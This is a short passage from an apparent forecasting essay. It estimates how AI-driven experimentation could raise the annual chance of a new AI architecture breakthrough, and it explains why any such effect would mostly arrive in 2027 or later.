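Historically, the chance of at least one breakthrough in a given year has been about 10 percent. If AI lets companies make 2.3 times as many independent attempts, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9^2.3, or about 22 percent. If the attempts overlap, so that their effective number grows only by a factor of √2.3, it rises to about 15 percent. Both figures are rough and assume that better experiments lead directly to more serious attempts at a new architecture, which nobody has shown.

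This increase applies mainly to 2027 and later. A new design needs months of testing and training, so an architecture that AI discovered in autumn 2026, when Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts, would probably not have reached a released frontier model by the end of the year.
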